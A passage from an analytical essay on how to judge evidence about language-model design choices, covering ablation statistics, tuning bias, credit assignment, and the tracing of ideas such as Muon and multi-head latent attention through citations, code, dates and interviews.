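The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. That gives $0.05/19 \approx 0.0026$, so a design must score at least about 3.0 standard deviations from the baseline to pass. Softpick and HybridNorm pass, but QK-norm, with a p-value of 0.012, does not. QK-norm may still help, because the correction reduces false alarms but also misses some real, modest gains.

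Three runs are also too few to measure the noise floor well. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation, estimated at 0.00208, runs from 0.0011 to 0.0131. QK-norm's lead is almost five times the low end of that range and less than half the high end. The high end is unlikely, because the team also trained QK-norm and Softpick three times each, and their scores varied less than the baseline's. Still, the calculation above treats 0.00208 as exact. A t-test, which allows for error in both the average and the spread, gives p-values of about 0.16 for that single QK-norm run and 0.11 for HybridNorm's, before any correction. HybridNorm therefore counts as a confirmed gain only if 0.00208 is treated as exact, which three runs can't justify.

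The repeated runs are better evidence. All three Softpick runs beat all three baseline runs. With three runs each for the design and the baseline, Zhao and colleagues get p-values of 0.0053 for Softpick and 0.015 for QK-norm, and they argue that these need no correction for the number of designs. That seems too generous, because they chose these two designs for repetition as the strongest of their kinds. Multiplying the p-values by 19 to correct for this raises them to 0.10 and 0.29. Softpick probably helps in this setting, and QK-norm may well help a little, but neither result meets the strict standard the paper sets for the other designs.

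The paper is also inconsistent about the runs behind the noise floor. It states in one place that each seed changed the order of the training data as well as the starting parameters, and in another that the order stayed fixed. If the order stayed fixed, the three runs leave out a source of variation and the true noise is probably larger.

### When the loss hides a failure

Many ablation tables report only the loss, which takes little compute to measure and is less noisy than task scores. However, the loss can understate how much a design change hurts task performance. Sigmoid attention had a loss of 2.547 compared with the baseline's 2.489, a difference that Zhao and colleagues put at 2.4%. A reader who saw only the loss would think it slightly worse than the standard design, but its average task score was 16 points lower.

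Much of the damage was on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, often by picking out one earlier word. Accuracy fell from 42% to nearly zero. Zhao and colleagues suggest that without softmax the model spreads its attention too widely to find a single word. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which don't require such a lookup, so it can barely change even when a model loses this ability almost completely.

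This explanation covers only part of the drop. The paper reports losses of 3 to 8 points on each of the other 11 tasks. Even if every one of those losses were 8 points, the average over 12 tasks would fall by about 11 points instead of 16. Either some of those figures are wrong or scores on other tasks fell more than the text suggests. The overall result is still far too large to be noise, and it recurred at 3 billion parameters.

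Two other failed changes, AttnRes and SSMax, scored almost the same on the tasks, but AttnRes's loss was 13% above the baseline's and SSMax's was only 3% above. Zhao and colleagues found this mismatch between loss and task scores mainly in changes to how attention weights its inputs, so it may be less of a problem for other components.

### Can a lab be right to adopt a change that fails the test?

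Zhao and colleagues used the same recipe for every design, because with separate tuning it would be hard to tell whether a gain came from the component or the tuning. A developer could reasonably object that a component that did badly was never tuned. The researchers point out that some changes did well without separate tuning. But the shared recipe was a conventional one for models like the baseline, which probably gave the baseline an advantage.

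Research on optimisers shows how large such an advantage can be. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW, the usual optimiser, with ten alternatives and tuned each one separately. The best value for weight decay, which controls how strongly training pulls the parameters towards zero, was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for an optimiser called Lion. Giving both the same value would have handicapped at least one of them. A new architecture may need its own settings too. LayerScale, which did badly in the Tencent tests, starts each block's contribution at a ten-thousandth of its normal size, and its inventors had tuned the rest of the recipe to suit this. Under the shared recipe, it may simply have needed longer to take effect.

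Some of the tests also made little use of the component being tested. Softmax-Cap limits attention scores to between −50 and 50, a precaution that some developers take when training on long texts. With passages of 1,024 tokens, attention scores almost never reached the limit, so the capped model was nearly identical to the baseline and performed about the same. This result doesn't show whether the cap is worthwhile at 100,000 tokens.

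A change can also have benefits that the average score doesn't measure. DeepSeek said it normalised queries and keys to keep attention scores from exploding. The Tencent baseline trained without trouble at both sizes, so QK-norm had no crash to prevent. A lab about to spend months on a single run could still justify using it to lower the risk of failure, even if it added nothing to the score. Similarly, a developer who wants to save memory would be pleased with a change that used less memory and only matched the baseline's score.

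It is harder to tell from an ablation table whether a result holds at other model sizes. In the Tencent team's tests, hyper-connections lost two points at 1.2 billion parameters and failed to train at 3 billion, yet DeepSeek used a version of them in a model with 1.6 trillion. These results don't contradict each other, because the two teams used different versions. DeepSeek constrained the mixing between paths because unconstrained hyper-connections had been unstable. The Tencent team tested a simplified version with two paths and left out part of the mixing because their code could not accommodate it. They accept that the method may help larger models.

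These objections don't account for every failure. More tuning probably wouldn't recover the 16 points that sigmoid attention lost. But anyone can say that a disappointing change may work at a larger scale, and outsiders usually can't afford to check. A poor result in a shared test is a reason to ask a lab for its own evidence, though it doesn't establish that the lab was wrong to adopt the change.

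### Dividing the credit between changes

Developers usually change several things between one model and the next, and the effect of one change can depend on another. Suppose a team is testing two changes, A and B, and trains a model with neither change, one with A alone, one with B alone and one with both. The scores below are invented.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without A** | 50 | 53 |
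| **With A** | 54 | 55 |

Adding A alone to the original model raises its score by 4 points, and adding B alone raises it by 3. Adding both raises it by only 5, perhaps because A and B partly solve the same problem. If the team instead starts from the finished model and removes one change at a time, removing A lowers the score by 2 points and removing B lowers it by 1. The separate effects add up to 7 points with the first method and 3 with the second, compared with a total gain of 5, although both methods use the same four scores correctly.

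Because the gains from A and B overlap, the order in which the team tests them can affect which model gets built. Suppose the team keeps a change only if it gains at least 1.5 points over the current baseline, and adds each success to the baseline, as Hugging Face recommends. If it tests A first, it keeps A and rejects B, which now gains only 1 point. If it tests B first, it keeps both, because A still adds 2 points. A historian who found B missing from the final design might conclude that it didn't work, even though the team would have kept it if it had tested B first.

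Changes can also depend on each other. A higher learning rate might ruin a training run, and an extra normalisation step might do nothing for a model that is already stable, but together they could allow faster training. Neither would appear useful if added alone, but each would appear essential if removed from the finished model.

The Shapley value is one way to settle on a single figure. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a coalition among its members. It takes the contribution that a change makes when added and averages this over every order in which the team could have added the changes:

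$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \Big[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \Big]$$

There are $n$ changes, $\pi$ runs through their $n!$ possible orders, $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of changes that come before change $i$ in that order, and $v$ is the score of a model with a given set of changes. In the invented example there are two orders. A contributes 4 points when it comes first and 2 when it comes second:

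$$\phi_A = \frac{4 + 2}{2} = 3, \qquad \phi_B = \frac{3 + 1}{2} = 2$$

The shares add up to the 5 points that the team gained. This is a fair way to divide credit, but it is a convention, and there may be no single experiment in which A adds exactly 3 points. The method also requires a model for every combination of changes, which means four models for two changes and $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ for ten, each trained several times if the noise matters.

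The Tencent results contain a real table of this kind. QK-norm alone gained 0.53 points, and selective attention, which learns to ignore distracting tokens, gained 0.45. A model with both gained only 0.23, or 0.75 less than the sum. The comparison combines the noise of four scores, and the shortfall is only about twice the error expected from noise alone, so it suggests that the two changes overlap but doesn't establish it. Detecting an interaction takes more repetition than detecting the effect of a single change.

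### How published tables can mislead

An ablation table shows only the experiments that a team chose to publish. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) criticises papers that propose many changes at once without showing which of them produced the improvement. Sometimes a single change is responsible, but readers conclude that all of them are necessary. Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that peer review encourages this because reviewers value technical novelty, whereas gains often come from plainer work such as better data processing or more thorough tuning.

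One example is the LSTM, a type of network from 1997 that was common in language modelling before the transformer. Researchers had published more elaborate architectures with better results. When Melis and colleagues tuned all the designs equally well, plain LSTMs performed best, so the earlier improvements, though real, had come from the tuning.

The same mistake has occurred more recently in work on optimisers. Inventors of new ones have often claimed to train a model up to twice as fast as AdamW, but many ran AdamW with a recipe borrowed from GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that a better learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. They found no alternative more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. An undertuned baseline favours the new method, whereas a shared recipe tends to favour the baseline.

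The remaining advantage shrank as models grew. The best alternatives, including Muon, were about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. DeepSeek chose Muon for V4 partly for its faster convergence. These results make the small-scale speedups in earlier papers a poor guide to what DeepSeek gained. They don't show that the choice was mistaken, because DeepSeek's models are far larger than any in the study and it also cited stability.

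Careful studies can disagree because they were run on different hardware. After extensive tuning, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) recommends AdEMAMix, MARS and a variant of Muon. In that study AdEMAMix and MARS beat Muon, whereas Wen and colleagues found Muon faster than MARS. Wen and colleagues trace most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. They used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, while the other study tuned most thoroughly with batches of 20,000 to 100,000. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, which favours optimisers that average the noise away. Each group had chosen batch sizes that suited its own processors.

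The timing of the measurement also matters. Researchers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimisers can cross several times as the rate falls. A table based on half-finished runs may therefore show the wrong optimiser ahead.

Selective reporting is harder to correct for. If a team tries 19 useless changes and publishes only the one that happens to score well, readers see a single test with a low p-value and can't tell that it needs correcting. Even when the published change does help, its measured gain will tend to be too large, because the team chose it partly for a lucky score.

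Results from small models don't always hold for large ones, whether a change helped or hurt. In Hugging Face's experience, a team can safely rule out a change for a large model if it hurts a small one, while a change that helps needs further testing. Ruling out changes this way saves a great deal of money, but it may also lead a team to discard something that only helps large models, and the team will rarely find out.

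MiniMax, a Chinese developer, found that a design's success in small-scale tests did not carry over to a larger scale. Ordinary, or full, attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. For an earlier model, MiniMax had mixed it with a form that needs less computation, growing only in proportion to the length. Sun recalls in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the mixture did as well as full attention on the popular benchmarks of the time and in the company's small-scale tests. At a larger scale, it was worse at multi-step reasoning. The team devised a new measure of this weakness and improved the mixture until it seemed to catch up, but did not know whether the measure would hold at a still larger scale. MiniMax returned to full attention in every layer for M2, a later model.

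The company also tested a different way to make M2 more efficient, in which some layers attend only to nearby tokens. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* reports that this version and full attention both scored 99 on two long-text tasks at 32,000 tokens, with mixed results on other benchmarks. At 128,000 tokens, on a task that involves finding the most common words in a text, full attention scored 90 and the more efficient version scored 72. If MiniMax had stopped testing at 32,000 tokens, its table would have shown a gain in efficiency with no apparent loss in performance. The Tencent study used 1,024-token passages, so it could not have detected the difference.

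## What do citations, released code and dates show?

Evidence of where developers got an idea usually comes from the works they cite, the code they release and the order in which documents appeared. An ablation can't show where an idea came from.

### What a citation can mean

In their report on Qwen3, Alibaba's developers write that they introduced QK-norm to keep training stable, and they cite a 2023 paper by Dehghani and colleagues at Google. The passage shows which version of the technique the team credits and why the team wanted it, but QK-norm is older than that paper. Zhao and colleagues trace it to Henry and colleagues in 2020, whereas Türkoğlu, who cites only the later paper, dates it to 2023.

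Writers also cite work that merely resembles their own. In a December 2024 blog post, Keller Jordan described Muon, an optimiser he invented and DeepSeek later used for V4. He discusses a very similar 2022 method by Tuddenham and colleagues but doesn't present it as a source. He suggests that the 2022 method had gone uncited because its inventors reported that a well-tuned standard method outperformed it.

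Other citations credit whoever had an idea first. In July 2025 Jordan added a dated passage to his 2024 post, saying that Carlson and colleagues had already used the same basic idea in work from 2015 and 2016. Without the date, a reader would probably take Carlson's work for one of Muon's sources. The idea might still have reached Jordan indirectly, through later research he drew on. Inventors of related methods also claim priority. Anil (2026), who had worked on an older optimiser called Shampoo, refers in a social media post to the "Shampoo family (renamed to Muon and friends)".

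Some citations are customary, or a courtesy to a colleague or likely reviewer. DeepSeek cites Vaswani and colleagues for the transformer, but we learn nothing specific to V4 from that. For multi-token prediction, it cites four works without indicating which of them the team learned from. One of Jordan's citations is a joke. Asked why Muon's central step is a good idea, he answers that "it just is" and cites Shazeer's 2020 paper, which introduced SwiGLU and credited divine benevolence for its success. A program that traced influence through citations would wrongly list SwiGLU as an ancestor of Muon.

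### How often does a citation reflect influence?

Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) surveyed 9,380 academics about 17,154 of their own citations. The academics reported that 54% of the cited works had little or no influence on them. Valenzuela and colleagues (2015) had outside judges assess 465 citations in computational linguistics. The judges decided that the citing paper used or extended the cited work in 14.6% of cases. The two figures measure different things, since a paper can change how an author thinks about a problem without supplying a method, and only that author would know.

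Economists face a similar problem when they use patent citations to trace how knowledge spreads. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty (2000) asked inventors about earlier patents that their own patents cited, and about a placebo, a patent of similar date and technology that they had not cited. Inventors were more likely to have learned something from the cited patents than from the placebos, but perhaps half the citations reflected no apparent communication. Part of the reason is that citations legally define what is new about a patent, and people other than the inventor add many of them. Alcácer and Gittelman (2006) found that examiners had supplied 63% of the citations on the average US patent.

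Nobody has run a comparable survey for reports on language models. These reports have no patent examiners, but their authors follow the usual academic customs. If a bare citation is the only evidence, a reasonable starting estimate is a 15% to 50% chance that the cited work made a real difference. The estimate should rise sharply if the developers also say what they took from the work or reproduce its details. Citations are more reliable when counted in the thousands, because noise matters less, but there are usually only one or two to show where a particular design came from.

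A missing citation is weak evidence too. DeepSeek uses the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, published in 1967, to constrain V4's residual connections. It names the algorithm in the text but gives no reference there, so counting references would miss a source that the team acknowledges.

### What released code can establish

Code is better evidence of what developers built than of why they built it. In *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*, Raschka examined the code for the open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025. He found that their attention layers add a learned constant, called a bias, when computing queries, keys and values. He had not seen this since GPT-2, and researchers commonly regard it as redundant. The code does not show why the biases are there. OpenAI may have tested them and seen a benefit, or an engineer may have left them in from older code.

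Most open-weight releases also leave out the training code, as Raschka notes of Llama, Gemma and gpt-oss. An optimiser is used only during training, so the released code would not reveal whether a developer had used Muon. Code can also contain features that a model never uses. For example, the library version of Qwen3 has an option to restrict attention to nearby tokens, but it is off by default. To find out whether a particular model uses such a feature, one has to check its configuration file.

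Türkoğlu used code to measure how much new models share with old ones. For each of the 164 language-model architectures with a date of addition in Hugging Face's transformers library, he checked whether the attention block, the feed-forward block and the decoder layer that combines them came from another model's code. The share of architectures that took at least two of the three from other models rose from 16% (7 of 43) for 2020 to 2023 to 57% (17 of 30) in 2024, 81% (39 of 48) in 2025 and 88% (38 of 43) in 2026, counting additions up to 13 November.

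This pattern may reflect a change around 2024 in how the library's maintainers write code, rather than a decline in invention. Contributors now add new models as "modular files", which are edits of existing ones, and are expected to reuse any block that already does the job. The same model might have been added as a self-contained file in 2022 and as a short edit of Llama in 2025. Türkoğlu says his data can't separate this change in coding practice from a real change in how labs design models.

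Reuse in the library doesn't measure influence either. Llama supplies 80 of the 288 borrowed blocks and DeepSeek-V3 supplies 13, but Meta had assembled Llama largely from other people's ideas, such as SwiGLU. A developer who took SwiGLU straight from Shazeer's paper would still be counted as borrowing from Llama if the library's version of the model reused Llama's block. Whoever prepared the model for the library may even have made the decision to reuse it. Influence like YOCO's on V4.1-Flash also need not involve any shared code.

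The comparisons are more useful for locating a change. Apart from the optional window, Qwen3's attention code differs from Llama's by two added lines and two altered ones, which apply QK-norm. Türkoğlu notes that a difference this small could still matter a great deal in training. He also searched 40 reports for developers who hid a borrowed component under a new name. He found five candidates, and none concealed where the technique came from.

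### How Muon reached DeepSeek-V4

Dates seem the most objective evidence of all, but they limit the possibilities less than one might hope. For idea A to influence design B, someone must have had the idea before the second team settled its design:

$$t_{\text{idea}}(A) < t_{\text{settled}}(B)$$

Outsiders rarely know when one team had an idea or when another chose its design. They know only when each team published, which is some unknown time later, and in the meantime an idea can spread through drafts, conversations and people changing jobs. A paper published after a model may therefore have influenced it. Dates rule this out only when the model's design was public before the paper's team had the idea.

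Bernstein and Newhouse released a paper on Shampoo and related optimisers at the end of September 2024, and Jordan announced Muon on Twitter days later, on 4 October. Jordan acknowledges in his post that Bernstein and Newhouse sent him their paper, whose appendix recommends the Newton–Schulz iteration that Muon uses. He adds that Bernstein had been posting theories about a closely related method for months before Muon existed. Without these acknowledgements, the close dates might have suggested that Muon and the paper were independent.

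The paper's central observation is that a simplified Shampoo does what Muon does. Shampoo multiplies the gradient $G$ on both sides by matrices built up from past gradients. If it uses only the current gradient, and we write $G = USV^T$ with the strengths of the different directions in $S$, those strengths cancel:

$$(GG^T)^{-1/4}\,G\,(G^TG)^{-1/4} = U S^{-1/2}\, S\, S^{-1/2} V^T = UV^T$$

This is the basis for Anil's remark about renaming. Muon adds momentum (a running accumulation of past gradients) and reaches the result with much less computation. The algebra proves a resemblance, and the acknowledgement shows that Jordan knew of the theory. He doesn't say in his post how much the theory guided him and how much he found by experiment. He reports that he and his collaborators inspected the updates from ordinary optimisers and found that a few directions dominated them, and he speculates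 that Muon helps by strengthening the rest. He doesn't say whether they looked before or after they had a working optimiser. He describes other choices, such as using AdamW for the model's output layer, as empirical.

The evidence that Muon worked is easier to date. On 15 October, a training run using Muon set a record in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, improving the speed by 35%. Seven researchers set the next twelve records, all using Muon.

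Jianlin Su (2024) published a long analysis of Muon in December. Jordan's post on Muon appeared at almost the same time, so Su worked from the code and from discussion on Twitter. Both were available before the post, so dating Muon from the post would place it too late. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Moonshot AI later tested the optimiser on larger models in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*. Su's analysis shows that one of these researchers had studied Muon closely by December 2024, but not when the company started its experiments or who proposed them.

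Jordan had asked whether Muon would work for models with more than 20 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Liu and colleagues trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens and estimated that Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW. They credit Jordan's optimiser, and they consider two additions crucial, weight decay and an adjustment to the size of each update.

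The adjustment has a clear rationale. Muon's update to an $n \times m$ matrix has $\min(n,m)$ directions of strength one, so the squares of its entries add up to $\min(n,m)$. The typical size of an entry is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{\min(n,m)}{nm}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\max(n,m)}}$$

which makes the entries smaller in larger matrices. Moonshot multiplies the update by $0.2\sqrt{\max(n,m)}$, which brings every matrix to a typical entry of 0.2, in line with AdamW. Developers can then keep the learning rate and weight decay they had already tuned for AdamW. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, offers this adjustment as one option and Jordan's original as another, and its documentation says whose method each one is. PyTorch later added Bernstein's version. Such notes are a better record of descent than most citations because they say exactly what came from whom.

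Labs adopted Muon quickly. Moonshot used a modified version for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, in July 2025, and another Chinese developer, Z.ai, used Muon for GLM-4.5 soon afterwards. By November, several major training frameworks supported it, according to *Muon Optimizer Guide* (Su, 2025). On the web page for Muon's code, *Muon* (2024), Jordan, Jin and colleagues name Moonshot as a user and link to its report. The page's suggested citation is dated 2024, though the page contains later material. These documents show that Muon spread after Moonshot's paper, but not that the paper caused the spread. The contest results were also public, and any lab could have run its own trials.

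DeepSeek cites both Jordan and Liu and colleagues in the V4 report, and here the citations have strong support. It says that it follows Moonshot in using weight decay and rescaling the updates, and its formula contains the same factor of $\sqrt{\max(n,m)}$. Its version of the Newton–Schulz iteration also contains a kind of fingerprint. The iteration pushes the strength $x$ of each direction towards one by repeatedly computing

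$$x \;\to\; ax + bx^3 + cx^5$$

and for the first eight steps DeepSeek uses $a = 3.4445$, $b = -4.7750$ and $c = 2.0315$. These are Jordan's numbers to the last digit. He had found them with what he calls an ad hoc method, and when Su tried to work out where they came from, he got different values for every size of matrix. For square matrices and five steps, his values of $a$ ranged from 3.297 to 3.389. Another team would be very unlikely to arrive at Jordan's three numbers independently, so DeepSeek almost certainly took them from his work or from a copy of it.

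Jordan's coefficients are fast but imprecise, and they turn a strength of exactly 1 into 0.70. For the last two steps, DeepSeek switches to $(2, -1.5, 0.5)$, which takes a strength of 0.70 to 0.97 and then to 1.00. Jordan's post also gives these coefficients, as a simple baseline, but they are weaker evidence that DeepSeek drew on the post, because anyone looking for round coefficients that bring strengths to 1 might choose them. We can't tell from the report whether the extra precision made V4 better, when DeepSeek first tried Muon, or whether Moonshot's results persuaded it to.

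### From hyper-connections to the constrained version

Zhu and colleagues at ByteDance released their paper on hyper-connections in September 2024 and presented it at a conference in 2025, so Zhao and colleagues cite it as a 2024 paper and DeepSeek cites it as a 2025 paper. A chronology built from references could easily be wrong by a year, which is a long time in this field.

DeepSeek clearly drew on the paper. In the V4 report, it writes out the original update rule, says that V4 computes its raw mixing weights the way hyper-connections do, and then lists the changes. Besides constraining how the parallel vectors mix, DeepSeek keeps the weights into and out of each layer positive and bounded so that signals don't cancel. The citation identifies a source and a problem to fix, the instability of the original. It doesn't show who at DeepSeek picked up the idea or what other remedies the team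 tried.

Xie and colleagues at DeepSeek described the constrained version in its own paper at the end of December 2025. The V4 report came out in 2026 and cites that paper as earlier work. But DeepSeek had to settle V4-Pro's architecture before training it on 33 trillion tokens, so it may well have chosen the constrained connections for V4 before the paper about them was public. Publication order is especially uninformative when both documents come from the same company.

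### False lineages in secondary accounts

Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek-V3 used hyper-connections, but the V3 report describes ordinary residual connections. Its equation for the feed-forward block adds the experts' outputs to the block's input. DeepSeek's V4 report confirms this, as it lists constrained hyper-connections among the upgrades over V3 and contrasts them with "conventional residual connections". Dates alone would not have revealed the error, because the V3 report appeared in December 2024, three months after the hyper-connections preprint. Zhao and colleagues may have confused V3 with DeepSeek's later research. The error matters because it suggests that the original hyper-connections had already succeeded in a model with 671 billion parameters, which would make their poor results in the Tencent tests seem peculiar to small models.

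The same paper says that PaLM's 540-billion-parameter model adopted squared ReLU. But according to the PaLM report, the model uses SwiGLU, and Google's team cites Shazeer's results as the reason. This is consistent with Meta crediting PaLM for LLaMA's SwiGLU layers. Nvidia did use squared ReLU in Nemotron-4.

A third description, of QK-norm with GEGLU as the standard combination in Llama 3 and Gemma 2, also seems wrong. Türkoğlu's comparison shows that QK-norm distinguishes Qwen3's attention code from Llama's, and that GEGLU is one of the differences between Gemma and Llama. Gemma 2 has GEGLU layers, but it caps its attention scores, and Google didn't replace the cap with QK-norm until Gemma 3.

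These mistakes occur in passing remarks about other people's models and don't affect the experiments, which Zhao and colleagues ran themselves. Authors and reviewers have less reason to check such remarks, which can then spread from paper to paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2003) studied a famous physics paper that had been cited with a misprint 196 times. Only 45 of the misprints were distinct, which suggests, by the same reasoning as for Jordan's coefficients, that most of these authors had copied the reference from someone else's list. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that only about a fifth of citing authors had read the original. The copying is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish how many had read the paper, because a person can copy a reference and still read the source.

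Careful writers make such errors too. Raschka labels his guesses about OpenAI's motives as guesses, yet he credits the gated linear unit to a 2020 paper, although Dauphin and colleagues introduced it in 2016. He also traces attention over a sliding window of nearby tokens to the 2020 paper Longformer and credits Mistral with making it popular, which would suggest that gpt-oss followed Mistral. In its announcement, OpenAI instead compares the pattern to GPT-3's. Raschka checked the GPT-3 paper and found that OpenAI had used a similar pattern in 2020 and cited its own Sparse Transformer. OpenAI therefore already knew the idea, though Mistral may have encouraged the company to return to it.

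Even a developer's own report can cite the wrong source for a technique. DeepSeek credits QK-Clip, which it decided not to use in V4, to Liu and colleagues' paper on scaling Muon. Moonshot appears to have introduced QK-Clip five months later, in the Kimi K2 report, because attention scores tended to explode when it used Muon in larger models. It had not yet described that problem when the earlier paper was written.

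## How reliable are interviews, talks and former employees' accounts?

People who worked on a model can answer questions that code and citations leave open, such as who had an idea, what problem they had in mind and what else they tried. How far to trust their accounts depends partly on what they could see. The researcher who made a change knows most about how the idea came up. An executive may have heard that story second hand but will often know directly why the company funded the work. A colleague on another team may know only what others in the office repeated, and a former employee's knowledge stops when they left. Readers usually can't tell what kind of access an anonymous source had.

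The speakers with the best access also tend to have the most at stake. In May 2026 Joshua Achiam testified for OpenAI in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and acknowledged under cross-examination that his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar, 2026). The jury could consider that when weighing his testimony, but someone who reads a blog post or watches a conference talk rarely learns what the author or speaker owns, and can't compel an answer.

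### The origin of multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) with its V2 model in May 2024, and both its chief executive and its technical report have explained it. MLA shrinks the KV cache, the store of keys and values for earlier tokens. Ordinary multi-head attention stores a separate key and value for every head. Grouped-query attention, a common economy, makes several heads share one key and one value. MLA instead compresses each token's vector $x_j$ into a much shorter latent vector $c_j$, from which each head $h$ can rebuild its own key and value:

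$$c_j = W_{\text{down}}\,x_j, \qquad k_j^{(h)} = W_K^{(h)} c_j, \qquad v_j^{(h)} = W_V^{(h)} c_j$$

Only $c_j$ has to go into the cache. Rebuilding every key at every step would be slow, but the model can avoid it, as *TransMLA* (2025) sets out, by moving the matrix over to the query:

$$q_i^{(h)} \cdot \big(W_K^{(h)} c_j\big) = \big(W_K^{(h)\top} q_i^{(h)}\big) \cdot c_j$$

The model then compares the transformed query directly with the cached vector, as if all the heads shared one long key. Most language models encode a token's position by rotating its queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. That rotation would come between the query and the matrix and prevent this direct comparison. MLA therefore encodes position in a small separate key, which it caches alongside $c_j$.

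Lecture slides from Tsinghua University work out the saving for DeepSeek-V3, which has 61 layers and 128 heads, with keys of 192 numbers and values of 128. MLA caches 576 numbers per layer, so the total per token falls as follows:

$$61 \times 128 \times (192 + 128) = 2{,}498{,}560 \quad\longrightarrow\quad 61 \times 576 = 35{,}136$$

Ordinary attention would need 71 times as many numbers as MLA, but this comparison overstates MLA's advantage, because a developer worried about memory would probably not have used ordinary attention at this size. Grouped-query attention with eight shared keys and values per layer would need 156,160 numbers, 4.4 times as many as MLA.

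In July 2024 Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, discussed MLA's origin with the Chinese business publication Waves. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* is an annotated English translation of the interview. The interviewer had heard that the idea came from a young researcher's personal interest and asked how it had come about. Liang answered that the researcher had summarised the main trends in how attention had evolved and "just thought to design an alternative". DeepSeek then formed a team that spent months getting the idea to work.

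The interviewer, not Liang, brought up the researcher's youth and personal interest. Liang didn't dispute either detail, but a retelling that attributes the whole story to him would overstate what he said. Because he ran the company, he was well placed to know about the team and the months of work. He may also have watched the idea develop, since Waves reported that he read papers, wrote code and joined group discussions every day. Still, he was describing someone else's thinking, and the interview neither names nor quotes the researcher.

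DeepSeek's report on V2 doesn't mention the researcher. It argues that the KV cache limits how many requests a machine can serve at once and how long they can be, and presents MLA as a way to shrink the cache without losing quality. The ablations compare MLA with ordinary attention at about 16 billion and 250 billion parameters. MLA cached 14% as much at the smaller size and 4% as much at the larger, and scored higher on most of the tests. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, the larger model rose from 57.5 to 59.0. DeepSeek compared grouped-query attention, MLA's main rival, with ordinary attention only in a separate experiment on other models, so the report doesn't compare it directly with MLA.

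Liang's answer is about how the idea for MLA arose, while the report is about why it was chosen. Someone who read only the interview might conclude that MLA was a lucky product of curiosity, and someone who read only the report might think that engineers set out to shrink the cache and worked out MLA from there. Both accounts can be true, since a researcher can have an idea out of curiosity and a company can fund it because it promises to save money.

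The two accounts may also overlap more than they seem. Liang doesn't say which trends the researcher had summarised, but some of the best-known changes to attention before 2024 were attempts to shrink the cache. Shazeer proposed in 2019 that all heads share one key and value, and Ainslie and colleagues proposed the grouped version in 2023. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) places MLA in the same series. Anyone surveying that work would have soon come across the memory problem, so the motive in the report may have been present from the start, though only the researcher could confirm this.

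Neither Liang nor the report settles why MLA performs well. Jianlin Su, who had analysed Muon for Chinese readers, later ran his own ablations for a series of posts titled *Transformer Upgrade Road* in an unofficial translation. He tested larger heads, the separate treatment of position and the sharing between keys and values, and found that all three probably contribute. He worked out this explanation after MLA had succeeded. MLA's speed gain is also smaller than its memory saving suggests. *MLAfication* (2026) reports that MLA produced 1.03 to 1.55 times as many tokens per second as grouped-query attention in the same number format. Keeping grouped-query attention and storing numbers in eight bits gave a speedup of 1.09 to 1.50 times in the same settings.

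### Researchers on their own models

Accounts of other design choices are easier to check because a named person describes work that he led. Sun was head of pretraining for MiniMax-M2 when he explained why the model kept full attention. He had direct access to the work, and MiniMax (2025) published a version of his account on 30 October, soon after releasing the model. It is not entirely clear whose words these are, because the company's site presents the text on Sun's behalf and uses "I" throughout, while the Hugging Face version uses "we".

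Sun also explains why the sliding-window version of M2 failed. His team had switched part of the model to sliding-window attention only after it had begun training with full attention. The team traced the model's weaker performance on long texts to attention heads that retrieve information from much earlier in the text, including induction heads. These heads had formed early in pretraining, and further training could hardly change them. In principle, the team could have identified these heads and kept full attention for them, but Sun writes that finding them all is nearly impossible.

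The model's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), supports much of this. It describes continued training on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The team tried several ratios of windowed to full attention, mixed the two within and between layers, and analysed induction and retrieval heads. MiniMax attributes the weaker performance on long texts to the window's limited coverage, which is compatible with Sun's explanation but less specific. The report comes from the same company, so it isn't independent confirmation, but it gives scores and settings that others could try to reproduce.

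Second-hand accounts already differ from Sun's. Scholak writes in a blog post that MiniMax converted a full-attention model to Lightning Attention, which needs less computation, and that the hybrid could not maintain the retrieval and induction heads. Sun connects those heads with the sliding-window experiment; the trouble with Lightning Attention arose in an earlier model. Anyone relying on Scholak's version would therefore link the induction-head problem to the wrong design. VentureBeat reports that MiniMax has since moved to a sparse form of attention for its M3 model, so Sun's reasons apply to a decision made in 2025, not necessarily to later models.

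Talks reach a larger audience and usually contain less detail. At Nvidia's GTC conference in 2026, Moonshot AI's founder, Yang Zhilin, explained his company's move to the Muon optimiser. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, he said that Muon had shown promise for learning more from each token, and that the team added QK-Clip because attention scores exploded in the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. A researcher who worked on the technique gave the same sequence of events in the post *QK Clip*, published around the time of K2's release, but placed the problem at hundreds of billions of parameters. Because the two accounts largely agree, they are good evidence of why Moonshot added QK-Clip.

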